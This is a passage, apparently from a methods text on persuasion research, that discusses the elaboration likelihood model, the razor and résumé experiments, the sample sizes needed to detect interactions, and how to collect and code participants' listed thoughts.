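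In the fourth study, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, with no source cue. The researchers varied the strength of each set separately. The table shows how much more students favoured the exam when the source was an expert or the arguments were strong, on a scale from −4 to +4. Students had less motivation to think if the exam wouldn't affect them soon, and less ability to think if they had to remember a number.

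| Information that the researchers varied | Less motivation or ability to think | More motivation and ability to think |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study 1: one-page résumé | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| Study 2: one-page résumé | −0.74 | 1.45 |
| Study 3: one-page résumé | −1.08 | 1.86 |
| Study 3: two-sentence summary | 1.86 | 1.09 |
| Study 4: two brief arguments | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Study 4: six longer arguments | 0.08 | 1.61 |

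The long résumé worked as arguments usually do, giving the expert an advantage only among students who were able and motivated to think. In the fourth study, the brief arguments had the pattern of effects usually seen with cues. Researchers evidently can't tell which kind of persuasion occurred just from the level of involvement at which information has its effect.

Two features of the results are problems for the unimodel. With the long résumé, distracted and uninvolved students favoured the exam somewhat more when the non-expert supported it than when the expert did. This reversal was too small to be reliable in the first two studies, but it exceeded one point in the third. The unimodel predicts that such students will miss the difference in expertise, so it should have almost no effect on them. In the fourth study, the brief arguments always came first, so length and position may each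 have contributed to the results.

### Replies from the two-route side

One reply is that a single feature can play more than one role in persuasion. Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, and a source can influence how people judge the arguments in such a message. Students who could concentrate may have read the letter more favourably when it came from an expert, which the elaboration likelihood model allows.

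Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated this. In the first three studies, they had students list their thoughts and then tested whether those thoughts mediated the effects on attitudes. Thoughts about the exam in general, together with new arguments the students came up with, accounted for the effects of the résumé, while thoughts about the arguments in the letter did not. They concluded that extensive source information can prompt people to think about an issue in ways that don't count as central or systematic processing in the two-route models, because those models measure only thoughts about the arguments presented.

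This is a fair criticism of how some researchers, including Chaiken and Maheswaran, have coded thoughts. It works less well against Petty and Cacioppo's theory, which counts a student who invents a new argument for the exam as elaborating. With the two-sentence summary, the effect of expertise did work through thoughts about the letter's own arguments, as in the answering machine experiment. Biased thinking therefore remains a good explanation for much of what happened among the attentive students.

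Another reply is that cue-based persuasion can involve complex reasoning, as Petty and Cacioppo wrote in 1986. A person may work hard to decide whether a speaker is arguing against his own interests, and still not consider whether the proposal is any good. In their view, people take the central route only when they think about the merits of the proposal. By this standard, a student who studies Whittaker's credentials and then takes his word has followed the peripheral route.

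The reply preserves the distinction but weakens a common test for it, because if a cue can require effort, its influence need not fade as people become more willing to think. Petty had suggested several reasons why it usually does fade, such as people forgetting the cue while working through the arguments, or finding it less relevant than the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that these explanations would apply to any brief piece of information followed by a longer one, and the results for the two brief arguments are consistent with this.

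Kruglanski and Thompson are right that the classic experiments mixed up the kind of information with its length and position. They also accept that the two-route models work very well when a brief cue precedes a longer message. Both sides agree that motivation and ability affect how much people think, but they disagree about whether cues and arguments change attitudes by different processes. The résumé experiments don't settle this because they never varied the résumé and the quality of the letter together, so they can't show whether students who studied the credentials were also weighing the arguments.

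For evaluating persuasion, what people were thinking about matters more than whether the mind uses one process or two. A long résumé takes effort to read, but it tells the reader little about whether a senior exam would improve teaching. Even if the unimodel is correct and there is only one process, researchers can still distinguish weighing the case for the exam from studying a résumé.

### Can the theory be wrong?

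A theory that gives one variable five roles can seem able to explain any result. If an expert persuades uninvolved readers, her expertise was a cue. If she persuades involved readers, her expertise was an argument or biased their thoughts. If she makes a weak message less persuasive, her expertise made readers think more. The explanation of the shampoo results raises this suspicion. O'Keefe similarly suspected that researchers would explain away any failure of strong arguments to persuade.

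The roles do address a real problem. *Persuasion: From Single to Multiple to Metacognitive Processes* describes how earlier researchers looked for a single effect of each variable, and a single process behind it, until inconsistent findings threatened the whole field. A theory that predicts when expertise will help and when it will backfire is more informative than an average over contradictory studies, provided it makes the prediction before the results are in.

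In a footnote, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Loureiro cite Bless and Schwarz's logical objection that the usual method infers elaboration merely from finding an effect. Elaboration may produce a difference between strong and weak messages, but such a difference can have other causes. Likewise, a cue's effect doesn't have to come from cue-based processing, as the résumé experiments illustrate.

The razor study is a better model than the shampoo study. The researchers established beforehand that celebrity was irrelevant to the product and predicted that it would matter mainly to uninvolved students. If the celebrities had influenced involved and uninvolved students equally, the researchers could not have explained this by some hidden relevance without contradicting their pretest. Researchers can also state in advance what thoughts they expect, and check involvement separately from attitudes. The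 complaint has much less force against a study like this than against an explanation made up afterwards.

### Checks before the main study

The pretest should measure the cue's relevance to the particular topic, using people like those in the main study. For the article on road charges, they could answer two questions about each possible signatory:

- Does this person's support tell you anything about whether the plan would work?
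- Does it make you more likely to believe the article's facts?

A professor of transport would probably fail on both, because her expertise is a good reason to trust a forecast about buses. A popular television presenter would be a better choice if readers like him but consider his opinion uninformative. The pretest should confirm that they like him, because a cue that is both irrelevant and unappealing is unlikely to change attitudes.

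When a study is about expertise itself, or about a label that names a language model as the author, the researcher can't switch to a television presenter as the source. The arguments should be ones that readers can assess without trusting the source, such as a comparison whose flaw is visible on the page. The researcher should also plan from the start to examine thoughts about the source separately from thoughts about the arguments.

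Length and difficulty also need to be controlled. A one-line byline differs from a 600-word article not only in being a cue but also in how long it is and how much effort it takes to read. The researcher can write a longer description of the source and a shorter set of arguments, then ask pretest readers how much effort each took, as Kruglanski and Thompson did in their third study. If the materials have to stay unequal because real articles have short bylines, the results apply to short cues and long arguments, and don't show that people generally find a source easier to judge than a reason.

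The best position for the cue depends on the research question. A name at the top of an article can affect how much of it people read and how they interpret it, so this position suits a study of ordinary bylines. A name at the end is a better test of a simple cue because it can't influence the first reading, provided that readers can't see it in advance or turn back to the article. However, it may carry extra weight because it is the last thing people see before giving their opinion. The unimodel also predicts that a convincing article can make its author seem more expert or trustworthy, so readers in the pretest should rate the source without having seen the article.

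## Crossing arguments, cues and motivation in one experiment

If a strong article about road charges persuades people more than a weak one, its readers probably took in some of the reasons. The comparison doesn't show whether people with less at stake would have taken in fewer reasons or relied on the author's name. To find out, researchers run a factorial experiment that varies the quality of the arguments, a cue such as the author's name, and people's motivation or ability to think. Two versions of each factor give eight combinations, and the researchers randomly assign each participant to one.

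The article on the road charge could give strong or weak reasons and carry the name of a popular or unknown television presenter. It could also say that the charge will start next year in the readers' own city or in a distant one.

### Reading the interactions

The quality effect is the average attitude after strong arguments minus the average after weak ones. The cue effect is the average with the attractive source minus the average with the ordinary one. Researchers calculate both effects separately for people with high and low involvement, then subtract:

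- Change in the quality effect = quality effect at high involvement − quality effect at low involvement.
- Change in the cue effect = cue effect at high involvement − cue effect at low involvement.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts two interactions with involvement. If argument quality has a larger effect at high involvement, involved readers probably examined the arguments more closely. If the cue has a larger effect at low involvement, uninvolved readers probably relied on it more.

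Including a cue is useful even to a researcher who cares only about arguments. If the effect of argument quality grows with involvement, the reason might be that involved people pay more attention to everything on the page or give more extreme ratings. Either should make the cue effect grow too, so a cue effect that shrinks is much harder to explain this way.

The design can also test whether the source changes how much people think, because such an effect would appear as an interaction between argument quality and the cue.

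Comparing each effect between groups who saw the same materials is more informative than comparing the quality effect with the cue effect inside a single group. Within a group, the relative size of the two effects depends on how bad the weak arguments are and how popular the presenter is, both of which the researcher chose.

### The razor experiment

Petty and colleagues used this design in their experiment with Edge razors, with 20 students in each of the eight combinations. Students worked alone through a booklet in which the Edge advertisement came sixth. The cover page named the promised gift, and the page before the advertisement told uninvolved students that Edge would be on sale only on the East Coast. Students in the same session had different versions, so differences between sessions couldn't explain the results.

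The strong advertisement called the Edge razor "scientifically designed". It promised unusual sharpness, a coating that prevented nicks and rust, a handle that didn't slip and a blade angle that gave the smoothest possible shave. It also claimed that Edge had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak advertisement called the razor "designed for beauty". It said that Edge floated, came in various colours, suited the bathroom, caused no more nicks than its competition and "can only be used once but will be memorable".

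The table gives the average attitude towards the razor in each group, on a scale from −4 to +4, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Endorsers | Arguments | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Citizens | Weak | −0.12 (1.81) | −1.10 (1.66) |
| Citizens | Strong | 0.96 (1.52) | 1.98 (1.25) |
| Celebrities | Weak | 1.21 (2.28) | −1.36 (1.65) |
| Celebrities | Strong | 1.85 (1.59) | 1.80 (1.07) |

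At low involvement, the two groups with strong arguments averaged 1.41 and the two with weak arguments averaged 0.55, so the quality effect is 0.86. The other effects are calculated the same way. The F statistic in the next table compares the size of an interaction with the variation expected by chance, so a larger F is harder to attribute to chance.

| Effect on attitude | Low involvement | High involvement | Interaction | Test of the interaction |
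|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments | 0.86 | 3.12 | 2.26 | F(1, 148) = 18.47, p < .0001 |
| Celebrities minus citizens | 1.11 | −0.22 | −1.33 | F(1, 148) = 5.94, p < .02 |

Both interactions are in the predicted direction. Arguments mattered more to involved students, and celebrities mattered more to uninvolved ones.

However, uninvolved students still responded to argument quality. The quality effect of 0.86 in this group was reliable (F = 5.40, p < .02) and not much smaller than the celebrity effect. The averages therefore don't support the claim in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online reference article, that these students "largely ignored the arguments". Involvement changed how much weight students gave to arguments and to celebrities. The materials may have contributed to the quality effect among uninvolved students, since most people can see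 without much thought that a close shave is a better reason to buy a razor than its ability to float.

The interaction between involvement and argument quality came mostly from the weak arguments. With strong arguments, involved students rated the razor about 0.5 points higher than uninvolved students did, a difference that could be due to chance. With weak arguments, they rated it 1.8 points lower. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that involvement makes weak arguments less persuasive, but little evidence that it makes strong arguments more persuasive.

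The average celebrity effect among involved students, −0.22, is also uncertain. With about 40 students for each kind of endorser, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.5, so the celebrities may still have helped a little.

An anonymous reviewer suggested instead that students might have been unable to evaluate both the endorsers and the arguments, and had to choose one. Petty and colleagues replied that the students had read at their own pace. Involved students also recognised the celebrities as often as uninvolved students did, and liked them as much. This is a good reply, because involved students evidently noticed and liked the celebrities but didn't think better of the razor as a result.

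Students also rated how likely they were to buy Edge, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones, and the gap was wider among involved students. The endorsers made no reliable difference. Attitudes correlated .36 with purchase intentions at low involvement and .59 at high involvement, which fits the hypothesis that argument-based attitudes predict behaviour better than cue-based ones.

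The evidence for that prediction is weak, though. The difference between the correlations was marginally significant (p < .07). The uninvolved students had also just read that they wouldn't be able to buy Edge locally, so they had reason to doubt they would buy it even if they liked it.

### Whether other studies find the same pattern

Christopher Carpenter tested the prediction about argument quality in a 2015 meta-analysis of published research. According to Simply Psychology, it combined 134 effects from many studies. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were thinking more, as the model predicts. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message.

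*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), an older meta-analysis, gives a better idea of how large and consistent the effects are. It estimates how involvement changed the persuasiveness of messages with strong arguments and, separately, of messages with weak ones. The table shows the results for studies in which involvement meant that the issue would affect participants' own goals. The unit is d, the difference between involved and uninvolved people in standard deviations.

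| Arguments | Number of effects | Average effect of involvement (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 18 | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Weak | 17 | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.14 |

Involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so. Both sets of results varied more between studies than chance would explain. For strong arguments, removing one unusual study made the rest consistent and raised the average effect to 0.41. For weak arguments, Johnson and Eagly had to remove four of the seventeen effects to achieve this, which left an average of −0.21.

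One of those four came from the razor experiment. The standard deviations in that experiment average about 1.64, so involvement lowered attitudes by about 1.1 standard deviations when the arguments were weak, roughly four times the average in the meta-analysis. The effect for strong arguments was typical, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The best-known demonstration of the pattern therefore shows a much larger effect than most studies find.

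*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* reports an experiment that varied argument quality, source reliability and the amount of elaboration. Quality and reliability both mattered, but elaboration changed neither effect, which conflicts with the prediction. A Bayesian model, which treats the argument and the source as evidence to combine by the rules of probability, fitted the results better.

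However, the participants were estimating how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim. They had to think about both pieces of information to answer, even when the character was supposedly not thinking much. The results are therefore evidence about how people expect others to reason, but only weak evidence about how inattentive people change their own minds.

### How many participants an interaction needs

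Researchers who choose a sample size to detect the average effect of argument quality will often recruit too few people to detect the interaction, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which is uncertain.

Let N be the total number of participants and σ the standard deviation of attitudes within a group. The standard error is the typical chance error in an estimate:

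- The average quality effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
- The interaction combines four quarters of the sample, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

An interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people.

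Interactions are also often smaller than average effects. For a study to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the .05 level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The next table applies this rule to a quality effect of 0.6 standard deviations among involved people, with different effects among uninvolved people.

| Quality effect among uninvolved people | Average quality effect | Interaction | People needed for the average effect | People needed for the interaction |
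|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 350 | 350 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 155 | 1,400 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 115 | 5,600 |

The top row describes a complete switch, in which uninvolved people ignore the arguments. Detecting the interaction then requires no more participants than detecting the average effect, because including people who ignore the arguments halves the average. A study of involved people alone would require only about 90 participants. In the second row, involvement doubles the effect, which is closer to a shift in weight, and detecting the interaction requires nine times as many participants as detecting the average effect.

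With 20 people per cell, or 160 in total, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, or an interaction between two factors of 0.89. On the razor scale, these are about 0.7 and 1.5 points. An interaction among all three factors would have to be about 2.9 points to have the same chance of being detected, so the razor experiment's failure to find one is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

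The razor experiment could easily detect an interaction as large as the 2.26 points it found for argument quality, but it could not reliably detect one as small as the 1.33 points it found for the endorsers. Even if 1.33 points is the true size of the endorser interaction, an identical study would find a significant result only about seven times in ten.

A researcher who used the razor result for argument quality to plan a new study would conclude that 66 people were enough. The averages from Johnson and Eagly imply a much smaller interaction, about 0.57 standard deviations (0.31 plus 0.26). Detecting that would take about 390 people, and a study with 160 would fail to detect it more often than not.

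Measuring attitudes beforehand can reduce these numbers. If earlier and later attitudes correlate .7 within each group, adjusting for the earlier ones removes about half the remaining variation and so roughly halves the sample needed. But people who have just stated an opinion may read differently or try to stay consistent, which could be one reason Carpenter found smaller effects in such studies. Measuring the earlier attitude some days before, among questions on other topics, is safer. Neither approach would have worked for Edge, because the razor was fictitious and participants had no earlier attitude towards it.

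### Ways to vary how much people think

Researchers usually vary motivation by varying involvement, but their methods differ widely. Some compared people who already cared about an issue with people who didn't. Those groups also differ in how much they know and how extreme their opinions are. Others gave the high- and low-involvement groups different topics, so any difference between the topics could explain the result.

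Random assignment doesn't help if the instructions change something besides involvement. In a series of studies by Peter Wright that Petty and colleagues discuss, people in the high-involvement group expected to evaluate a soybean product and also received background information on why the decision mattered to their families and finances. They may have learned from that information which features of the product to look for. The problem was more obvious in an advertising study that Johnson and Eagly excluded. High-involvement participants read as if they were planning a purchase, while the others had to judge the alliteration and rhyme and count how often "you" appeared, which distracted them as well as keeping them uninvolved.

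Johnson and Eagly also showed that involvement has different effects depending on why people care:

- When the issue affects people's own goals, as in the exam studies, involvement increases the effect of argument quality.
- When the issue touches people's values, involvement makes them harder to persuade. Across 15 studies the average effect was −0.48, and it was negative even for strong arguments.
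- When people expect others to judge their opinion, involvement makes them slightly harder to persuade (−0.17), apparently whatever the quality of the arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggest that a moderate opinion is easier to defend in company.

Chaiken's first experiment belongs to the last group, because her involved students expected to discuss the topic later. They may have read more carefully and still have been reluctant to change their opinions much. For the road charge, a researcher should not recruit environmental campaigners as the involved readers, because they care about the plan for reasons of values and might resist a message against it however good its arguments were.

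The razor experiment avoided most of these problems but had others. Uninvolved students expected to choose a toothpaste, and the booklet contained a toothpaste advertisement, so they may have saved their attention for that advertisement. The promised gift and local availability also varied together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

Other methods change people's ability to think, or rely on differences that already exist between people.

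| Method | How researchers use it | What else may differ | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Tell people that the proposal will or won't affect them soon. | People who expect to be affected may like or dislike the proposal for that reason alone. | Hold the topic and information constant, and check that people noticed the consequences. |
| Distraction | Give people a second task during the message. | People may miss the arguments altogether, or become irritated. | Use a mild task and test whether people understood the message. |
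| Time pressure | Play a recording fast or limit reading time. | People may hear or read less of the message, and a fast speaker may sound more confident. | Test understanding, and ask what people thought of the speaker. |
| Need for cognition | Compare people who enjoy thinking with people who don't. | The groups may differ in education, knowledge and reading skill. | Measure these differences, and treat the result as a correlation. |

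Distraction and time pressure are useful because they can reduce thinking among people who care about the issue. But people can't evaluate an argument they never heard, so if a distracted group responds equally to strong and weak messages, the researcher has to show that its members understood what the messages claimed.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, is easy to measure with a questionnaire. Simply Psychology describes a 1986 study by Cacioppo and colleagues in which argument quality had more influence on people who scored high on this trait. Experimenters cannot assign the trait at random, so the pattern could come from other traits that people who enjoy thinking tend to share.

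Varying both involvement and distraction gives better evidence than varying only one, because they have different side effects. If the effect of argument quality rises with involvement and falls with distraction, the simplest explanation for both results is a difference in the amount of thinking.

### Whether a quality effect requires conscious thought

When strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, researchers usually infer that people deliberately considered the arguments. Handley and Runnion (2011) challenged this inference in *Evidence that Unconscious Thinking Influences Persuasion Based on Argument Quality*. They built on experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis in which people read a lot of information about four apartments. Those who were then distracted for three minutes favoured the best apartment over the worst more strongly than those who judged at once or spent the three minutes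 thinking. Dijksterhuis concluded that the distracted participants had continued to weigh the information unconsciously.

Handley and Runnion had 144 students at Montana State University listen to strong or weak arguments for a senior exam that might soon affect them. The recording ran at 220 words per minute. Smith and Shaffer had found that argument quality affected attitudes when people heard a message at conversational speed, but not at this faster speed. Some students reported their attitudes immediately. Others first spent three minutes either thinking about the exams or doing a demanding task, spotting repeated numbers.

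| After the message | Attitude after strong arguments | Attitude after weak arguments | Quality effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered immediately | 6.16 | 5.74 | 0.42 |
| Thought for three minutes | 6.00 | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Did the number task | 6.62 | 5.44 | 1.18 |

On this nine-point scale, only the effect after the number task was significant. Handley and Runnion concluded that students had evaluated the arguments unconsciously while busy with the numbers.

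The evidence for this is weak because, as in Chaiken's first experiment, the overall interaction was not significant (F(2, 138) = 1.54). Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the quality effect after the number task was 0.85 points larger than the average of the other two effects, with a standard error of about 0.49 (p = .08). Each cell had only 18 to 33 students, and Handley and Runnion ask for replications before anyone changes the theory.

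The attitude measure is another problem because two of its eleven questions were about how convincing the message was and how strong its arguments were. Students who noticed the difference in argument quality could answer these questions differently without changing their minds about the exam.

Daniel Lassiter and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People may form an impression as they receive the information. If so, those who are then distracted report that impression, while those told to think replace it with a judgment based on the few points they can remember. Handley and Runnion reply that students who answered immediately should then have shown a quality effect too. But those students did show a small effect, and its confidence interval extends to almost 1.2 points, nearly the size of the effect after the number task, so the reply would be convincing only with a much larger group.

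Even if students did all their thinking while they listened, the experiment gives reason to be cautious about the usual inference. A quality effect shows that the difference between the messages affected people's attitudes, but not when they noticed the difference or how much effort they made.

Handley and Runnion suggest adding a cue to the design, such as an author with high or low credibility. If they are right, students who answer immediately should rely on the author's credibility, and students who do the number task should rely on the arguments. Adding the cue would give the experiment twelve cells, and the main prediction would be an interaction, so the experiment would need many more than 144 students.

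## Collecting and coding people's thoughts

Researchers use thought listing to find out what people were thinking as they read a message. People write down the thoughts they had, and coders sort each one into categories. Timothy Brock and Anthony Greenwald developed the technique in the late 1960s. It later spread to clinical psychology, and *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content* (Cacioppo et al., 1997) reviews its use there.

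### The listing task

Cacioppo, Glass and Merluzzi (1979), in *Self-Statements and Self-Evaluations*, published the full instruction they gave participants. They were studying social anxiety, and their 58 participants were men who expected to talk to a woman they had never met. Since they had borrowed the method from persuasion research, it needs little adapting for an article on road charges:

1. Give the task soon after people finish reading, and don't announce it beforehand. People who know they will have to report their thoughts may produce more of them.
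2. Ask for everything that went through their minds while they read, whether it concerned the plan, the author, themselves or anything else, and whether it was favourable, unfavourable or neither. Tell them that their answers are anonymous and that spelling and grammar don't matter.
3. Provide a page of boxes and ask for one thought in each. Cacioppo and colleagues drew twelve boxes and told the men that this was probably more than they needed. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, allowed up to ten thoughts and told people that listing none was acceptable. Without such remarks, people may invent thoughts to fill the page.
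4. Stop after a fixed time. Cacioppo and colleagues allowed 2.5 minutes. A longer limit gives people more opportunity to think of something new while they write.
5. If participants will code their own thoughts, ask them to go back and mark each one with a plus, a minus or a zero. They can also rate their confidence in each thought at this point.

Even with a neutral instruction, people may guess that the researcher wants their thoughts about the message and leave out other reactions. *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002) raised this concern about people who simply refuse to change their minds. In an earlier study by Jacks and Cameron, people said they were fairly likely to resist a message by telling themselves that nothing could change their opinion, but only six of the 109 relevant thoughts they listed took this form.

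Cameron and colleagues had about thirty people listen to a speech against the death penalty and list their thoughts. Of them, 88% listed at least one thought supporting their existing view and 50% listed a counterargument. Only 9% criticised the speaker, 6% expressed anger or a similar feeling, and nobody declared their opinion unshakeable. The participants may have had few such reactions, or may not have thought them worth writing down.

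In the main experiment, other students copied out ready-made responses after the same speech. Those who copied statements saying that nothing would change their minds moved 1.40 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.43 points for those who copied neutral sentences. A reaction that people rarely list may therefore still affect their attitudes. But each group had only about twelve students, and they copied the responses instead of thinking of them themselves.

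### Before or after the attitude scale

If people list their thoughts before they rate the plan, the listing may change their attitude toward it, because someone who only skimmed the article now has to think about it. This is a particular problem with uninvolved readers, who are in the experiment to show what happens when people think little. If people rate the plan first, they may forget some of their thoughts or list ones that justify their rating.

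When the effect on attitudes is the main result, it is safer to measure attitudes first, with a few short questions, and ask for thoughts immediately afterwards. A researcher with enough participants can randomise the order and check whether it affects the attitude ratings. Neither order can show whether the thoughts caused the attitudes.

### What to code

Coders need to make three separate decisions about each thought:

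- Favourability: does the thought support the position the message defends, oppose it, or do neither? "What a clever way to rob motorists" contains praise but opposes the plan.
- Target: is the thought about the arguments, the source or something else? "Arguments" should include any reason for or against the plan, even one that the article didn't mention, because a reader who thinks of a new reason is elaborating.
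- Origin: did the reader repeat a point from the message or add something?

Suppose that Ruth and Karl each list four thoughts after reading the professor's article.

| Reader | Thought | Favourability | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The buses in the other city did get faster. | Favourable | Arguments | Repeated |
| Ruth | Ten minutes less would get me home in time to cook. | Favourable | Arguments | Own |
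| Ruth | Nurses on night shifts would have to pay, because there are no buses then. | Unfavourable | Arguments | Own |
| Ruth | This page is hard to read on my phone. | Neutral | Something else | Own |
| Karl | A professor of transport ought to know. | Favourable | Source | Own |
| Karl | She sounds sensible. | Favourable | Source | Own |
| Karl | She probably lives next door to her office. | Unfavourable | Source | Own |
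| Karl | I still have to buy bread. | Neutral | Something else | Own |

The thought favourability index summarises the favourability codes:

Index = (favourable thoughts − unfavourable thoughts) / total number of thoughts

Ruth and Karl both score (2 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. But three of Ruth's four thoughts were about arguments, and none of Karl's were. To separate argument-based from cue-based persuasion, researchers should therefore report how many thoughts were about each target and calculate the index separately for thoughts about the arguments.

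In Peter Wright's soybean studies, coding comments by target showed a difference that a count of all comments would have obscured. Wright expected involved people to make more comments of every kind. According to Petty and colleagues, they did make more comments about the message, but uninvolved people made more about the source. This result is only suggestive because Wright had also given the involved group extra background information.

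A thought's origin helps show how much a person elaborated on an argument. Someone who writes that the buses got faster has taken in that argument but may not have evaluated it. Ruth's thought about cooking is better evidence of elaboration because she connected the argument to her own life.

The index has several limitations:

- It ranges from −1 to 1 however much people think. One favourable thought out of one gives the same score as eight out of eight.
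- A score of 0 can mean that people had mixed thoughts or only neutral ones.
- It is undefined for someone who lists nothing, so the researcher must decide in advance how to treat such people.
- It is coarse when people list few thoughts. With a single thought, it can only be −1, 0 or 1.

Researchers also calculate this score in different ways. Lindenberger subtracted the number of favourable thoughts from the number of unfavourable ones and divided by the number of relevant thoughts, so a higher score meant more counterarguing. This formula excludes Ruth's irrelevant thought about her phone and gives her a score of −0.33. Any comparison between studies has to account for these differences.

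### Who should code the thoughts

Either participants or trained judges can code the thoughts. Participants know what they meant, but judges apply the same standard to everyone. The choice of coder can change the results. In the social anxiety study, judges found that men in the anxious group listed an average of about 2.0 negative thoughts about themselves, compared with 1.2 in the other group, a reliable difference. When the men coded their own thoughts, the groups didn't differ reliably.

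One man wrote that he was "a little nervous, but not much", which the judges counted as negative, though he might reasonably have marked it zero himself. The number of negative thoughts correlated about equally with the men's ratings of themselves whether the judges (−.32) or the men (−.34) did the coding, so neither set of codes was clearly better.

For persuasion studies, judges seem the better choice for coding target and origin, which takes some training. Participants' own codes are a useful check on favourability, particularly for short or ironic thoughts. But people who have just changed their minds may code their thoughts to match the new attitude.

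Judges shouldn't know which version of the message a participant read. This is difficult because a thought such as "the bus lanes explain it" reveals the version, and because judges need to compare the thoughts with the message to code origin. A sensible arrangement is to have some judges code favourability and target from a shuffled list of thoughts, and others code origin with the articles in front of them.

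Two judges should code at least part of the material independently. In the anxiety study, a second judge agreed with the first on more than 95% of the thoughts examined. Percentage agreement can be misleading when one category is very common, because judges who use it for almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

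Suppose two judges agree on 92% of thoughts. If each codes 50% as favourable, 30% as unfavourable and 20% as neutral, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%, and kappa is .87. If each codes 90% as favourable and 5% as each of the other two, chance agreement is 81.5% and kappa is only .57. Researchers usually treat values above about .6 as substantial agreement. Cameron and colleagues reached a kappa of .76 with their more detailed codes for ways of resisting a message.

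Lindenberger instead reported correlations between two coders' scores, which ranged from .80 to .93. This is a weaker check, because the correlation would be perfect even if one coder always counted one more thought than the other.

### The distraction experiment

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, used thought listing to investigate two explanations for why distracting people can make a message more persuasive. One was thought disruption, the idea that distracted people can't think of as many objections. The other was effort justification, the idea that people who work harder to follow a message value it more because they want the effort to have been worthwhile.

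The thought-disruption and effort-justification explanations both predict that distraction will make a message more persuasive if it is easy to argue against. If the message is hard to argue against, thought disruption predicts that distraction will make it less persuasive, while effort justification still predicts an increase.

In the first experiment, 132 students heard a message in favour of higher tuition fees at their university. Some heard arguments that were easy to counter, and others heard ones that were hard to counter. As they listened, students noted where an X flashed on a screen. The distraction had four levels, from none to very frequent flashes. Students later had 2.5 minutes to list their thoughts, and judges agreed on 92% of the codes.

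More distraction made students more likely to accept the easily countered message and less likely to accept the other one. Effort justification can't easily explain why distraction would make a message less persuasive, so the attitude results fit the thought-disruption explanation better.

The listed thoughts, which were supposed to explain the attitudes, were less convincing. If distraction interrupted people's thinking, distracted students should have listed fewer objections to the easily countered message and fewer favourable thoughts about the other message. This would have appeared as an interaction between distraction and the type of message, but the first experiment found no significant interactions on any of the thought measures.

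The second experiment used messages in favour of lower tuition. Distraction again had opposite effects on the persuasiveness of the weak and strong messages. This time, as predicted, distracted students had fewer objections to the weak message and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one.

Together, the experiments provide good evidence that distraction interferes with thinking about the arguments, though this comes more from the attitudes than from the lists of thoughts. The first experiment had only 16 or 17 students in each combination of distraction and message, so it could easily have missed a real interaction in something as variable as a short list of thoughts.

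### When thought listing fails

Thought listing failed more completely in the razor experiment. Students listed an average of 1.18 thoughts about Edge razors, and the manipulations affected attitudes, but none affected these thoughts.

The timing of the thought listing was probably to blame. Students listed their thoughts only after reading all twelve advertisements and answering questions about brand names, another product and Edge itself. Petty and colleagues thought the measure would have been more sensitive straight after the Edge advertisement. But asking for thoughts at that point would have spoiled the cover story, which presented Edge as one of several products.

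The students could still judge the arguments when asked, even though few could report what they had thought while reading. When Petty and colleagues asked about the reasons for using Edge, students who had seen the strong arguments rated them as more persuasive (5.46 on an 11-point scale) than the others rated the weak ones (4.03). A null result from a thought-listing task given late is therefore poor evidence that people weren't thinking.

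Testing how much people remember can't replace thought listing. Students recalled an average of 1.75 of the five arguments for Edge, none of the manipulations changed this number, and recall was uncorrelated with attitudes. The delay may have weakened both recall and thought listing, but Greenwald found that recall was only weakly related to opinion even on an immediate test.

The manipulations did affect memory for the brand name, but not in the same way as attitudes. Involvement raised the share of students who recalled the name from 42% to 60%, yet involved students who saw weak arguments liked the razor less. Among uninvolved students, celebrity endorsers improved attitudes but reduced the share who recognized the name in a list, from 85% to 70%.

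People can remember an argument well because they thought it was ridiculous, so recall is more useful for checking whether distracted people heard the message.

### Asking people how hard they thought

Asking people to rate how much they thought about a message is quicker than collecting and coding their thoughts. Lindenberger calls such ratings subjective measures of elaboration, and calls the number or share of relevant thoughts an objective measure. Listed thoughts are not fully objective, since they also depend on what people remember and decide to report, but listing them doesn't require people to judge their own effort.

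The two kinds of measure agree only partly. Lindenberger cites a 2008 study by Barden and Petty that found correlations between .30 and .57. Lindenberger tried to vary perceived and actual thinking independently in two experiments at Queen's University in Canada, to see whether they have separate effects.

In the first, 180 students read a message in favour of legal cannabis. Two of the three groups had to keep a complicated abstract picture in mind while reading, which was supposed to reduce their thinking. Everyone then took a ten-question quiz on the message. The two distracted groups received feedback unrelated to their real scores. Students in one were told that they had answered two more questions correctly than average, which suggested that they had thought deeply, and students in the other were told that they had answered two fewer. The undistracted group received no feedback.

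Students then rated their attention, thought, effort and knowledge on a scale from 0 to 4 and listed their thoughts.

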